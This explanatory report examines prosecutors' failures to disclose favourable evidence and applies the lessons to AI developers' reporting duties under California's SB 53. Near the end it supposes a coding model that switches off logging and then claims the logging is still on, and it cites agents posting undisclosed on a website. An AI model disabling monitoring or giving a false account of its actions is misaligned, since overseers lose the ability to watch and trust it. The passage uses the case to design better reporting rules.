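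Later figures are less specific. In a sample of 1,290 files, the police fully met their disclosure duties in 57% and prosecutors in 58%, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The article's headline, that evidence was disclosed "in less than 60 per cent of cases", is misleading because the police partly complied in another 37%.

According to HMCPSI's *Annual report 2025–26* (2026), its inspectors assess more than 2,000 files a year. In July 2025, HMCPSI and the police inspectorate reported on 120 files, fewer than half of which met the national standard when the police first submitted them. The standard covers the whole file, so this figure doesn't measure how often disclosure failed. The December 2020 inspection appears to be the latest devoted to disclosure in ordinary Crown Court cases.

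### Is there an "epidemic"?

In 2013 Alex Kozinski, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote that there was an "epidemic" of Brady violations. He was dissenting from his court's refusal to rehear *United States v. Olsen*, and he cited a list of recent decisions as support. The Appeal's *The Epidemic of Brady Violations* similarly argues that prosecutors across the country regularly withhold evidence that could damage their cases. Angela Allen-Bell, a law professor who has studied Louisiana, told Moreno that violations there are "not rare" and "not occasional".

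McAward replies that "there is not quantitative evidence of an epidemic". Even a long list of cases does not show what share of prosecutions involve violations, and 20 violations a year, concentrated in a few states, is a small number for a country the size of the United States. The word "epidemic" also suggests that the problem is growing. Gross and colleagues had too little data to identify trends in most kinds of misconduct. They could show that a few kinds had become less common, but concealing evidence was not one of them.

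This is a good objection to Kozinski's evidence, but it does not show that he was wrong. Courts would find few violations whether prosecutors rarely committed them or committed many and hid them well. McAward does not treat the problem as minor. On average, the defendants in these 386 cases spent longer in prison than people who were later exonerated.

The English results suggest that withholding is more common than American court findings indicate, but they don't support the claim that prosecutors hide evidence in most cases. Applying the English percentages to the United States would be a guess, because the Brady rule does not require prosecutors to give the defence a list of unused material, and American prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about what gets disclosed. A random sample of American case files would settle much of the argument, but the United States has no national inspectorate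 to take one.

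## Why does favourable evidence go undisclosed?

McAward collected 386 Brady violations found by American courts. In about half, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the case. In roughly a third, a prosecutor had the evidence and hid it on purpose. In the rest, a prosecutor had it but failed to disclose it through carelessness or poor judgement. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another. For example, the threat of prison might deter a prosecutor from hiding a laboratory report, but it would not lead a prosecutor to disclose a report they had never heard of.

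### Hiding evidence on purpose

McAward used the courts' written opinions to sort the violations by who had withheld the evidence and whether they meant to. In The Observer's *Notre Dame professor leads largest ever research on prosecutorial misconduct* (2025), she said that bad faith meant "you did this on purpose". Good faith was "kind of the catch-all category" for everything else and did not mean that anyone had behaved well.

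Intent is hard to judge from court rulings, because a court can find a Brady violation without deciding why it happened. If the judge doesn't discuss motive, a reader has to infer it from the facts, such as whether the prosecutor had read the undisclosed document or denied that it existed.

By this method, prosecutors acted in bad faith in 66% of the violations they committed, and in 74% of those in homicide cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Those percentages also let us work out roughly what happened in other cases:

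| | Homicide cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 189 | 197 | 386 |
| A prosecutor alone withheld the evidence | 112 (59%) | 77 (39%) | 189 (49%) |
| The prosecutor did so in bad faith | 83 (74% of 112) | 42 (55% of 77) | 125 (66% of 189) |

Outside homicide, prosecutors committed fewer than half of the violations, and only a little over half of those were deliberate. Since homicide cases are probably overrepresented among known violations, the 55% may be a better guide to ordinary cases than the 66%. But people who hide evidence deliberately may also hide it better, so courts may miss more of their violations.

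Prosecutors give a different account. *Why Do Brady Violations Happen?*, published in The Champion, a magazine for defence lawyers, describes interviews in 2010 with 35 current and former state prosecutors from seven offices. It concludes that most violations probably result from negligence, biased judgement or mistakes, but notes that research is limited. Prosecutors would rather call themselves careless than dishonest, so the interviews probably understate deliberate concealment. Court decisions may overstate it because they overrepresent the worst cases.

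It can also be hard to tell whether prosecutors withheld evidence deliberately or through confusion. *Evidence Suppression by Prosecutors* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2018) describes the case of John Thompson. New Orleans prosecutors tried him for an armed robbery before trying him for a separate murder, so that a robbery conviction would weaken his defence to the murder charge. One prosecutor received a laboratory report on blood from the robbery and said he had put it on a colleague's desk, but the colleague denied ever seeing it. The office also seems to have avoided finding out Thompson's blood type, which did not match. Years later, a dying prosecutor confessed to a colleague that he had withheld evidence, and neither reported it. Thompson had spent 14 years on death row and was less than four weeks from execution when a private investigator found the blood evidence in 1999. At a retrial,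 a jury acquitted him of the murder.

In Forensic Magazine's *Study is Largest-ever Examination of Brady Violations*, McAward suggests that some prosecutors are so sure of the defendant's guilt that they will break the rules to get a conviction. One prosecutor in the 2010 interviews reasoned similarly about delaying disclosure. If the defendant did it, he asked, "why should I help the defense win its case" by discrediting a witness any earlier than the law required?

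### Evidence that never reaches the prosecutor

The *Kyles* rule makes prosecutors answerable for what the police know, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence reaches them. In 51% of the violations McAward studied, the evidence "never even made its way to the line prosecutor", the one handling the case.

The police were responsible for 31% of the violations. In 57% of those, or about 18% of all cases, officers acted in bad faith by deliberately withholding evidence. In the other 13% or so, they failed to pass it on for other reasons. McAward attributes the good-faith failures to inadequate training and resources. The remaining 20% of violations presumably involved others on the prosecution team, such as fire marshals.

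The problem is worse in large cities. The Los Angeles prosecutors' office works with nearly a hundred law enforcement agencies, each with its own way of keeping records. Investigations also produce far more digital material than they used to, and outside companies may store or examine some of it. Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* calls one common result "possession without review". The police, a laboratory or a vendor has the evidence on file, and the prosecutor can truthfully say they never saw it.

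Sometimes the law keeps prosecutors from seeing favourable evidence. A police officer's personnel file may record that the officer has lied before, which is impeachment evidence if the officer testifies. In *Brady's Blind Spot*, Abel describes state laws and local policies that stop prosecutors from looking at these files. Police unions have also used lawsuits, legislation and political pressure to keep the Brady rule from applying to the files. Where such restrictions exist, an honest and careful prosecutor can violate the rule without any way of knowing it.

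Part of this problem is simple to fix. In one office in the 2010 interviews, the police gave prosecutors two copies of every document, one to review and one to pass to the defence. Officers then don't have to decide what a prosecutor might want, but this doesn't help with documents an officer never wrote or has thrown away.

### Too many cases and too little training

Gershowitz (2025) argues in *Accidental Brady Violations* that many prosecutors are too inexperienced, overworked and poorly trained to recognise favourable evidence in their files. He illustrates this with nearly two dozen recent cases.

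Prosecutors can have far more cases than professional standards recommend. According to *The State (Never) Rests* (Gershowitz and Killinger, 2011), those standards suggest a limit of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year for each prosecutor. Prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, have had 300 or more cases open at once, and those handling misdemeanours in Fort Worth have had 1,200 to 1,500 each. Large offices also have 15% to 33% of their posts vacant. As senior prosecutors leave, nobody with much experience remains to train the new ones, and many offices teach the Brady rule only once.

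Poor training may explain a mistake that came up repeatedly in the 2010 interviews. Appeal courts use the materiality test to decide whether to overturn a conviction, but prosecutors often used it before trial to decide what to disclose, even in states whose law required more. Many offices told their staff "when in doubt, disclose" without saying what the doubt should be about. In one office with that rule, prosecutors did not disclose that a robbery victim had been drunk when identifying the suspect, because they reasoned that this had nothing to do with whether the defendant committed the robbery.

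Overload clearly leads to some violations, but these sources don't show how many, because none compares disclosure in busy offices with that in quieter ones. Overload can't be the whole explanation, since federal prosecutors generally have fewer cases than prosecutors in big cities but committed a disproportionate share of the violations in the Garrett study.

### Believing the defendant is guilty

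A prosecutor who has time to read the file may still misjudge what is in it. People tend to look for and remember evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call "confirmation bias". Criminal lawyers often speak of "tunnel vision", in which investigators settle on one suspect and interpret everything else in that light.

Burke (2007), in *Brady's Brainteaser*, explains how this can lead an honest prosecutor to withhold evidence. Suppose a prosecutor learns that an important eyewitness to a robbery is an alcoholic, but does not know whether she was drunk that night. To apply the materiality test, the prosecutor has to do two things:

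1. Imagine how the trial would go without the new information. The prosecutor readily remembers the second eyewitness, the defendant's admissions and the stolen goods in his pocket. It is harder to remember that he also denied parts of the story, or that some of the goods are still missing. So the case seems stronger than it is.
2. Ask how much the new information would change. The prosecutor looks for reasons to discount it: the witness may have been sober, and even a drunk person can recognise a face. So the information seems weaker than it is.

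Both errors make disclosure less likely, so they don't cancel out over many cases. A prosecutor could go through these steps in good faith and decide that the jury doesn't need to know about the drinking.

Burke supports the argument with well-known psychology experiments. In one, people who were asked to find out whether someone was an extrovert wrote questions such as how the person would liven up a party, which make almost anyone sound outgoing. People who were looking for an introvert asked what made the person uncomfortable in large groups. In another experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime. Each side found flaws mainly in the study it disagreed with, and both became more convinced of their original view.

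None of those people were prosecutors, but two later experiments come closer to a prosecutor's situation. Lucas, Graif and Lovaglia (2006), in *Misconduct in the Prosecution of Severe Crimes*, had volunteers play the prosecutor in a murder or an assault case, and found more misconduct in the murder case. O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, gave volunteers a police file to read. Those who had to name a suspect partway through became more biased towards believing that person was guilty than those who waited until the end. Asking people why their theory might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to think of other suspects did not.

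There is still little direct evidence about working prosecutors. These experiments show that ordinary people make the kind of mistake Burke describes, and it would be surprising if prosecutors didn't make it too. But the experiments don't measure what share of violations this mistake causes. McAward's data doesn't measure that either, because the good-faith category includes both biased judgement and simple carelessness.

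### What a prosecutor gains by hiding evidence

Daughety and Reinganum built a mathematical model of deliberate concealment. A prosecutor discovers evidence that proves the defendant innocent and has to choose whether to disclose it. Disclosure ends the case, which is worth nothing to the prosecutor. Hiding the evidence leads to a conviction, with these possible consequences (the letters here are simpler than the originals):

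- S is what a conviction is worth to the prosecutor's career.
- m is the moral cost of knowingly convicting an innocent person. It varies from one prosecutor to another.
- d is the chance that the defendant later finds the evidence. The conviction then falls, and the prosecutor loses S.
- i is the chance that a judge then investigates the prosecutor.
- v is the chance that the investigation proves what happened.
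- k is the penalty if it does.

The expected payoff from hiding the evidence is:

S × (1 − d) − m − (d × i × v × k)

A prosecutor hides the evidence if m is less than S × (1 − d) − (d × i × v × k).

An example with invented numbers shows what matters most. Suppose a prosecutor gains 100 from a conviction and loses 200 if penalised for withholding evidence. Suppose also that the defendant has a 5% chance of finding the evidence, a judge investigates 20% of the time, and half of investigations succeed.

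| | Prosecutors hide the evidence if their moral cost is below |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 94 |
| Penalty ten times as high | 85 |
| Defendant's chance of finding the evidence rises to 50% | 40 |
| Both changes | 0 (nobody hides it) |

When a failure to disclose evidence is very unlikely to be discovered, even a much harsher penalty does little to deter it, because the prosecutor will probably never face that penalty. A higher chance of being discovered puts the conviction at risk and makes the penalty more credible.

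The table keeps the chance of an investigation fixed, but in the full model judges also respond to prosecutors. Investigating is a burden, so a judge does it only if the prosecutor seems likely enough to have cheated. If judges expected every prosecutor to be honest, they would never investigate, and some prosecutors would start hiding evidence again. So in the full model concealment never disappears completely. Real judges can also face consequences for investigating. After Judge Thomas Goethals found that prosecutors in Orange County, California, had a "chronic failure" to disclose evidence about jailhouse informants, the office used its right to object to judges to remove him from important cases. An appeal court called the practice abusive but allowed it in 46 murder cases.

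Daughety and Reinganum then consider two prosecutors working together, both of whom benefit from a conviction. If only one of them sees the evidence, that person alone decides whether to hide it. If both see it, either can disclose it, so it stays hidden only if both want to hide it. For example, if each would independently hide it 30% of the time, it stays hidden in 30% of cases when one prosecutor sees it, but in only 9% when both do.

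Prosecutors in the model therefore avoid sharing such evidence. Someone who wants to hide it has no reason to tell a colleague who might disclose it. The colleague also benefits by not knowing, because they gain from the conviction without guilt or risk of punishment. If judges can't see how a team shares its information, the model predicts that only one member will know about the evidence. Thompson's missing laboratory report fits this pattern, although a single case can't test the theory.

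Office culture can encourage or discourage disclosure. If colleagues who would have hidden the evidence make life difficult for someone who discloses it, more evidence stays hidden. In the 2010 interviews, no office rewarded good disclosure, and former prosecutors described heavy pressure to win. But in one office that disclosed nearly everything, several prosecutors independently praised the same colleague for following the policy even though it hurt the case.

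Daughety and Reinganum cite research suggesting that career incentives affect prosecutors. For example, federal prosecutors who win longer sentences tend to have better careers afterwards, and prosecutors facing re-election try to win more convictions at trial. That research does not show that the same incentives make people hide evidence. The model assumes that the evidence proves innocence and that the prosecutor knows it. Most real evidence is less clear, and a prosecutor who still believes the defendant is guilty may have hardly any moral qualms about withholding it. Career incentives and confirmation bias can therefore reinforce each other.

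Prosecutors can also avoid having to disclose evidence by not looking for it. In work that Daughety and Reinganum cite, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2011) argue that mandatory disclosure may discourage prosecutors from searching for more evidence, since they would have to hand over anything that helped the defence. This could leave an innocent defendant worse off.

### The Post Office and Horizon

All of these causes seem to have played a part in one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches. In England and Wales it could also investigate and prosecute them without the police or the CPS. By 2015 it had won about 700 convictions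 in cases involving Horizon data.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls in branch accounts. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability but had kept telling courts that the system was robust.

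The judgments and a later public inquiry showed how this happened. In August 2010 an internal Post Office report defended Horizon and advised against an independent review. It said the Post Office would have to disclose any such investigation in court, and would have to stop prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had affected the accounts of about 40 branches. The meeting notes listed harm to ongoing court cases as one risk of revealing the bug.

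That autumn, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. She blamed Horizon, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for information about its faults. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote in an email that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". He may well have believed that Horizon worked.

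The Post Office also depended on Fujitsu for its knowledge of the Horizon software. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office started weekly calls to pool what its departments knew about Horizon. Within weeks, Clarke reported hearing that someone had ordered the minutes of the calls to be destroyed. Convicted subpostmasters did not see his advice until their appeals, more than seven years later.

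An AI developer is in some ways closer to the Post Office than to an ordinary prosecutor. The Post Office's business depended on Horizon, the product whose faults it had to disclose. Admitting in one trial that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on hundreds of earlier convictions and on the accounts of every branch. A prosecutor who discloses a witness's old conviction usually puts only one case at risk.

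### Which remedies reach which causes

Gershowitz and McAward recommend checklists. A good checklist would set out specific steps for prosecutors to take, who belongs to the prosecution team, and whom to ask for each kind of evidence. An office could also keep a list of police officers who have been dishonest, so that prosecutors know when to look for impeachment evidence. Gershowitz suggests replacing a single lecture with short quizzes and exercises throughout the year, using invented cases.

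These measures could help with evidence that gets lost or that nobody recognises. McAward argues that preventing good-faith errors may do considerably more good than focusing only on punishing bad faith, especially outside homicide cases. But a checklist works only if people fill it in properly, and the English inspectors found faults in most of the police lists of unused material.

O'Brien's experiment suggests that, before withholding an item, prosecutors could write down why their theory of the case might be wrong. General training about bias probably helps less, because people can know about confirmation bias and still not notice it in themselves. Burke points out that tougher penalties are unlikely to change the decisions of people who don't realise they are withholding anything.

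| Cause | What could reach it | Counterpart in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate concealment | A higher chance of discovery, combined with penalties; more people who see the evidence | A manager leaves a bad result out of the model report to protect a launch |
| Broken information flow | Checklists that say whom to ask; automatic copying of files | A test team or contractor finds a problem, but the people writing the report never hear about it |
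| Overload and poor training | More staff; short, repeated exercises | Testers have a few days before launch and no time to investigate an odd result |
| Biased judgement | A decision by someone with no stake in the case; written reasons for doubt | Researchers who trust the model dismiss a bad result as a fault in the test |
| Career incentives | Rewards for disclosure; less emphasis on winning | People whose pay and reputation depend on the launch decide what to report |
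| Not looking | A duty to investigate | The company never runs a test that might go badly |

Internal rules are the natural remedy for several of these causes. Scheck (2010), in *Professional and Conviction Integrity Programs*, argues that self-regulation by prosecutors' offices can prevent violations better than threats from outsiders. The 2010 interviews partly support him, since office policy and culture influenced disclosure more than the law did. But the researchers rarely found an office that checked its own past decisions, even by reviewing a few files at random.

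An AI company could apply the two-prosecutor model by automatically sending every pre-release test result to several teams. Someone who wanted to hide a result would then need all of them to stay silent. But the protection would be weaker than the drop from 30% to 9% suggests, because that calculation assumes the two prosecutors decide independently. Colleagues who all own shares in the company and all think the result is a fluke are likely to make the same choice.

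## What happens when only important results must be disclosed?

A rule that covers only important evidence lets prosecutors withhold a lot of favourable evidence without breaking the rule. In two studies of Brady claims, the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence in about 23% of cases, and more than half of those defendants lost because the evidence was not material. Most of the rulings examined in one of the studies look reasonable. But prosecutors have to apply the same test before the trial, when they can only guess. Developers have to make a similar guess about "material" risk under California's AI law, which doesn't specify which tests they have to run.

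### Predicting what a court will think

Prosecutors must apply the materiality test before trial, without knowing what the defence will argue or how the witnesses will perform. A court applying the test after the trial has both the transcript and the withheld evidence. Garrett and Gershowitz quote the legal scholar John Douglass, who found it "curious" that prosecutors must disclose a category of information "that cannot be defined until after trial".

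The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bagley* (1985). The government had charged Hughes Bagley with drug and firearms offences. Its two main witnesses were security guards who had worked undercover for a federal agency. Before trial, Bagley's lawyer asked about any "deals, promises or inducements" to witnesses. The government mentioned none and handed over signed statements in which both guards said nobody had promised them a reward. But both had signed contracts to be paid if the agency was satisfied with the results, and each received $300 after the trial. The prosecutor said he had not known about the contracts and would have disclosed them if he had.

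A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Bagley of the firearms charges but convicted him of the drug charges. Bagley found the contracts more than two years later through a freedom of information request. The same judge then ruled that disclosing them would not have changed the verdict, partly because the guards had said so little about drugs. Justice Marshall drew the opposite conclusion from the same transcript. He reasoned that the guards had given the only incriminating evidence on the charges that sent Bagley to prison, so their brief testimony showed how weak the case was. The majority sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether there was a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

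The missing contracts had also affected the defence. Bagley's lawyer asked one guard whether agents had pressured him, and dropped the subject when the guard said no. A lawyer who knew about the contracts would have had much more to ask, but nobody can say how the guard would have answered.

Marshall's main objection was that the test invites prosecutors "to gamble, to play the odds, and to take a chance" that the evidence will later seem unimportant. They can withhold evidence that plainly helps the defence and, if it comes to light, argue with hindsight that it was not material. An appeals court had already complained about "gamesmanship by some prosecutors" after the Supreme Court began to tighten the test in 1976, according to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice.

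Hoeffel and Singer (2017) argue that the word "material" in *Brady* originally meant only "relevant". They point out that the Court used it in that ordinary sense elsewhere in the same opinion.

### How courts apply the test

Garrett and Gershowitz started with 110 rulings in which courts found that withheld evidence was favourable but not material. They excluded seven in which the defence had received the evidence late but in time to use it, which left 103.

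In 79 of the 103 failed claims (77%), the evidence was purely impeachment evidence. Only 23% involved any exculpatory evidence, compared with 53% of the cases in which courts found a Brady violation. Courts seem to give especially little weight to a witness's criminal record. Undisclosed convictions or investigations of witnesses came up 16 times among the failed claims but only twice among the 81 successful ones, and neither of those two involved a conviction. The samples are too small to show that courts treat such evidence unfairly, and the jury had often already heard other reasons to distrust the witness.

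Nearly all the courts stated the test correctly. Garrett and Gershowitz then asked how they had applied it. In 55 rulings the reasoning was purely "evidence-based", which means that the court considered how the withheld evidence might have affected the jury. In seven it was purely "guilt-based", meaning that the court looked only at how strong the prosecution's case had been. Another 38 mixed the two, and four gave practically no reasons. (One ruling counts twice because it treated two pieces of evidence differently.)

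The guilt-based approach can fail badly. In *Hill v. Wetzel*, a double murder case, the main evidence was the confession of a woman with borderline intelligence. The withheld police files included support for her earlier statement that someone else had committed one of the murders. The court called the documents "clearly exculpatory" but dismissed them by citing her confession, without discussing whether they cast doubt on that confession.

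Still, Garrett and Gershowitz thought that the vast majority of the 103 rulings were reasonable. In one case, the prosecution had failed to disclose a witness's pending charges, but the jury already knew about his 20 convictions. They caution that they did not read the trial transcripts and relied on each court's own account of the evidence, which is likely to make its decision look sensible. Another reason for caution is Garrett's earlier study of people later cleared by DNA tests, which found that judges had often dismissed errors at their trials as harmless because the evidence of guilt seemed so strong.

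A reasonable ruling can also have bad effects on what prosecutors do next. In *United States v. Garcia*, a federal prosecutor had told a witness that the government would ask for a lighter sentence for him and consider his help in a state case. The government later told the court that the witness had received no offer for that help. The conviction stood because the jury knew that the witness had a plea deal and expected a shorter sentence. In *United States v. Dones-Vargas*, local police had paid a witness $400 without telling the federal prosecutors. Five other witnesses had described drug deals with the defendant, so the payments probably didn't affect the verdict. But as Garrett and Gershowitz point out, the ruling gave the police little incentive to communicate better with prosecutors.

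### How much the test excuses

Courts found that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence in 184 of the 808 cases, or 23%. These are the 81 violations plus the 103 failed claims. The true figure may be higher, since a court can reject a claim as immaterial without deciding whether the evidence was favourable.

*Material Indifference* (Ridolfi, Joslyn and Fries, 2014) is a useful comparison. It started with a random sample of 1,497 federal decisions that cited *Brady*, of which 620 decided a Brady claim on its merits. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published the study with a university project on misconduct. The association's foundation paid for the study, and one of the authors worked for the association. The association has an obvious interest in showing that courts are too lenient towards prosecutors, and this matters most where the researchers had to judge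 whether evidence was favourable.

| | Garrett and Gershowitz | Ridolfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 808 | 620 |
| Favourable evidence withheld, violation found | 81 | 21 |
| Favourable evidence withheld, but not material | 103 | 124 |
| Total withheld | 184 (23%) | 145 (23%) |
| Share of these that the prosecution won | 56% | 86% |

The two studies cover different years, so the matching 23% comes from different cases. The gap between 56% and 86% is harder to explain. The 2014 study covered only federal courts, and it included some decisions in which the court had never called the evidence favourable.

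Courts were even less likely to find a violation when prosecutors disclosed favourable information late. According to NACDL's *How Courts Are Impeding Fair Disclosure in Criminal Cases*, a summary of the same study, prosecutors did this in another 65 cases, usually after the trial had started, and courts found a violation in one of them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the odds in Marshall's gamble. Suppose a defendant has a 5% chance of finding withheld evidence. If finding it always overturned the conviction, the prosecutor would lose 5% of the time. If the defendant then wins only 44% of the time, as in the first study, the prosecutor loses about 2% of the time. With the second study's 14%, the prosecutor loses less than 1% of the time. The risk is higher when the withheld evidence proves innocence, because a court would almost certainly rule it material, and lowest when the evidence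 might have swayed one or two jurors.

### Why have a threshold at all?

In *Bagley*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if every failure to disclose favourable evidence counted as an error, "no matter how insignificant", prosecutors would face an impossible burden and no verdict would ever be secure. A large investigation produces thousands of documents, and a determined lawyer could probably find something mildly helpful in most of them. Few people would want to retry a murder case because the jury heard about only 20 of a witness's 21 convictions. Retrials are expensive, and witnesses may forget or die in the meantime.

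Garrett and Gershowitz also oppose abolishing the test. They doubt that a slightly lower bar, such as a reasonable "possibility" of a different result, would change much, because few of the 103 cases were close.

These are good reasons not to overturn every conviction, but weaker reasons to let a prosecutor withhold evidence in the first place. Handing over a witness statement before trial is much easier than holding a second trial. Marshall therefore proposed separate rules for disclosing evidence and for overturning convictions. Prosecutors would have to disclose everything that might reasonably be considered favourable to the defence. When they failed to, the conviction would stand only if they could show beyond a reasonable doubt that the evidence would have made no difference.

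He anticipated the objection that this would make no difference in practice, since prosecutors could still get away with withholding minor items. He replied that people treat an instruction to disclose everything of a certain kind differently from an instruction to disclose some of it. Courts could also discipline prosecutors who repeatedly broke the rule, and prosecutors would be less inclined to risk withholding evidence if they had to prove that it was harmless.

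### Disclosing everything favourable

A rule like Marshall's already exists in legal ethics. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which states can adopt or change. Under Rule 3.8(d), prosecutors must disclose in good time all evidence or information they know of "that tends to negate the guilt of the accused" or makes the offence less serious.

The American Bar Association's *Prosecutor's Duty to Disclose Evidence and Information Favorable to the Defense* (2009) explains the rule with a hypothetical case. A man is accused of assaulting a woman and stealing her purse. She and a bystander picked him out of a line-up. Two other eyewitnesses said they did not see the attacker in the same line-up, and an informant blamed someone else. The prosecutor interviews all three and concludes that the eyewitnesses didn't get a good look and that the informant is lying.

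The materiality test might allow the prosecutor to say nothing, but Rule 3.8(d) requires the prosecutor to tell the defence about all three. The rule has no exception for minor or unreliable evidence, because the defence should decide whether it is worth using. The prosecutor must also disclose the evidence before any guilty plea, and cannot ask the defendant to give up the right to see it.

Other bodies have read such rules in the same way. The New York City Bar Association's *Prosecutors' Ethical Obligations* (2016) finds no materiality limit in Rule 3.8. In Texas, a disciplinary appeals board held that prosecutors may not withhold favourable information on the ground that they personally consider it immaterial, according to TDCAA (2016), the state's association of prosecutors. But Schimpff (2012) objects that the American Bar Association's reading conflicts with a federal law that requires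 prosecutors to hand over a witness's statement only after the witness has testified for them.

It isn't clear how much a broader rule changes what prosecutors do. In the 2010 interviews, prosecutors often used the materiality test before trial even where state law required them to disclose more. English law has no materiality test, yet English prosecutors still wrongly hold back some favourable evidence. A broader rule removes the need to predict a verdict, but somebody still has to recognise that an item is favourable.

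### A duty to disclose is not a duty to look

Rule 3.8(d) is also narrower than *Brady* in one respect, because it covers only what the prosecutor actually knows. The American Bar Association says that the rule doesn't require a prosecutor to read a large file or obtain the police files unless it is obvious that they contain something favourable to the defence. In the purse case, the prosecutor must pass on what the police said about the line-up but normally doesn't have to ask whether there were other witnesses.

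The Brady rule goes further, because it also covers what the rest of the prosecution team knows. But it covers only evidence that someone on the team already has, so it does not require anyone to interview a new witness or run another laboratory test.

Under some rules, such as the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.8*, a prosecutor must not intentionally avoid pursuing evidence because it may damage the prosecution's case. Such a rule would cover a prosecutor who cancelled a blood test for fear of the result, but not one who never thought of ordering the test or who could plausibly say that the laboratory was too busy.

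A broad duty to disclose may also discourage prosecutors from looking for evidence, but the police and the defence investigate too. An AI developer often has sole access to a model before release, so if the developer doesn't run a test, probably nobody will.

### Both gaps in California's AI law

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks that are "material". It also excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. A developer whose model gives dangerous chemistry advice therefore has to judge how much of that advice was already public.

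Before passing the law, the California Legislature narrowed some of its incident categories to events that actually cause harm. As with the police payments in *Dones-Vargas*, a serious failure may have no consequences if it happens to harm no one.

The law also imposes only a weak duty to look for risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The final law still lets developers choose which tests to run.

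Whether a model's deception counts as important depends largely on judgement. Suppose a company uses a new model to write software and logs everything the model does. Engineers review 4,000 tasks and find three in which the model switched off the logging and then said it was still on. The tasks were harmless, and the engineers fix the problem the same day.

The company must report this to the state if three conditions hold:

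1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It probably did, although someone might call it a software bug.
2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It did.
3. It happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the law.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose the safety team raises its estimate of the chance that this model causes a catastrophe within a year from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The change sounds material when described as a tripling of the risk, but not when described as a rise of 0.002 percentage points. The condition doesn't specify which comparison to use, and replacing "material" with "significant" would not help. Both estimates are guesses, so a team that would rather not report could settle on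 2 in 100,000 without lying.

A prosecutor's prediction at least concerns a trial that will end in a verdict. The catastrophe in this example will probably never happen, even if the company misjudged the risk, so events are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Having several conditions makes a missed report more likely. Suppose an incident meets all three, and the company recognises each condition 80% of the time. If those judgements are independent, the company will report 51% of such incidents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

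### A trigger that leaves less to judgement

A redrafted rule could ask what the model did and leave the importance of the event to whoever reads the report:

> A developer must report every occasion on which a frontier model disabled, altered or bypassed a monitoring or access control without permission, or gave a false account of doing so. This applies regardless of the cause, whether anyone was harmed, or whether the developer considers the event important. The developer must report events in ordinary use within 15 days and events in tests in a quarterly report. The quarterly report must also state what share of the model's internal use the developer monitored, and list every test the regulator requires, with the result or the words "not run".

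Under this wording, the company would have to report all three events, though it could add that it considers them trivial and explain the fix. The second paragraph requires the company to look for such events, because otherwise it could reduce its number of reports by monitoring less or dropping a test.

Engineers would still have to judge what counts as a control and whether the model had permission to change it. The regulator would have to choose the required tests and replace outdated ones. It might also receive hundreds of minor reports and overlook the one that mattered, which is a version of the Supreme Court's argument about burden. It would help to report each event in one line giving the date, the control and what the model did.

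Marshall's distinction between the duty and the penalty would be useful here too. A state could require developers to report every such event, but fine them for a missed report only if they could not show that the event was harmless.

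## How fully have AI developers reported unfavourable results so far?

Outsiders who have rerun AI developers' tests have mostly got similar scores. Developers have done less well at explaining why their results show that a model is safe, and at reporting incidents promptly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not disclose an incident in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) wrote thousands of posts on a German website. Outside researchers found the posts and published them. The company has since voluntarily reported six other incidents. More serious accusations against it, including that it broke California's AI law, remain unproven.

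### Rerunning the tests

A false score is the easiest kind of misreporting to catch, because anyone who can use a released model can usually repeat the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference |
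|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error, which measures how far Epoch's score might be off by chance. A result beyond about 2 in either direction would have suggested a real discrepancy, and none went beyond 1. Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

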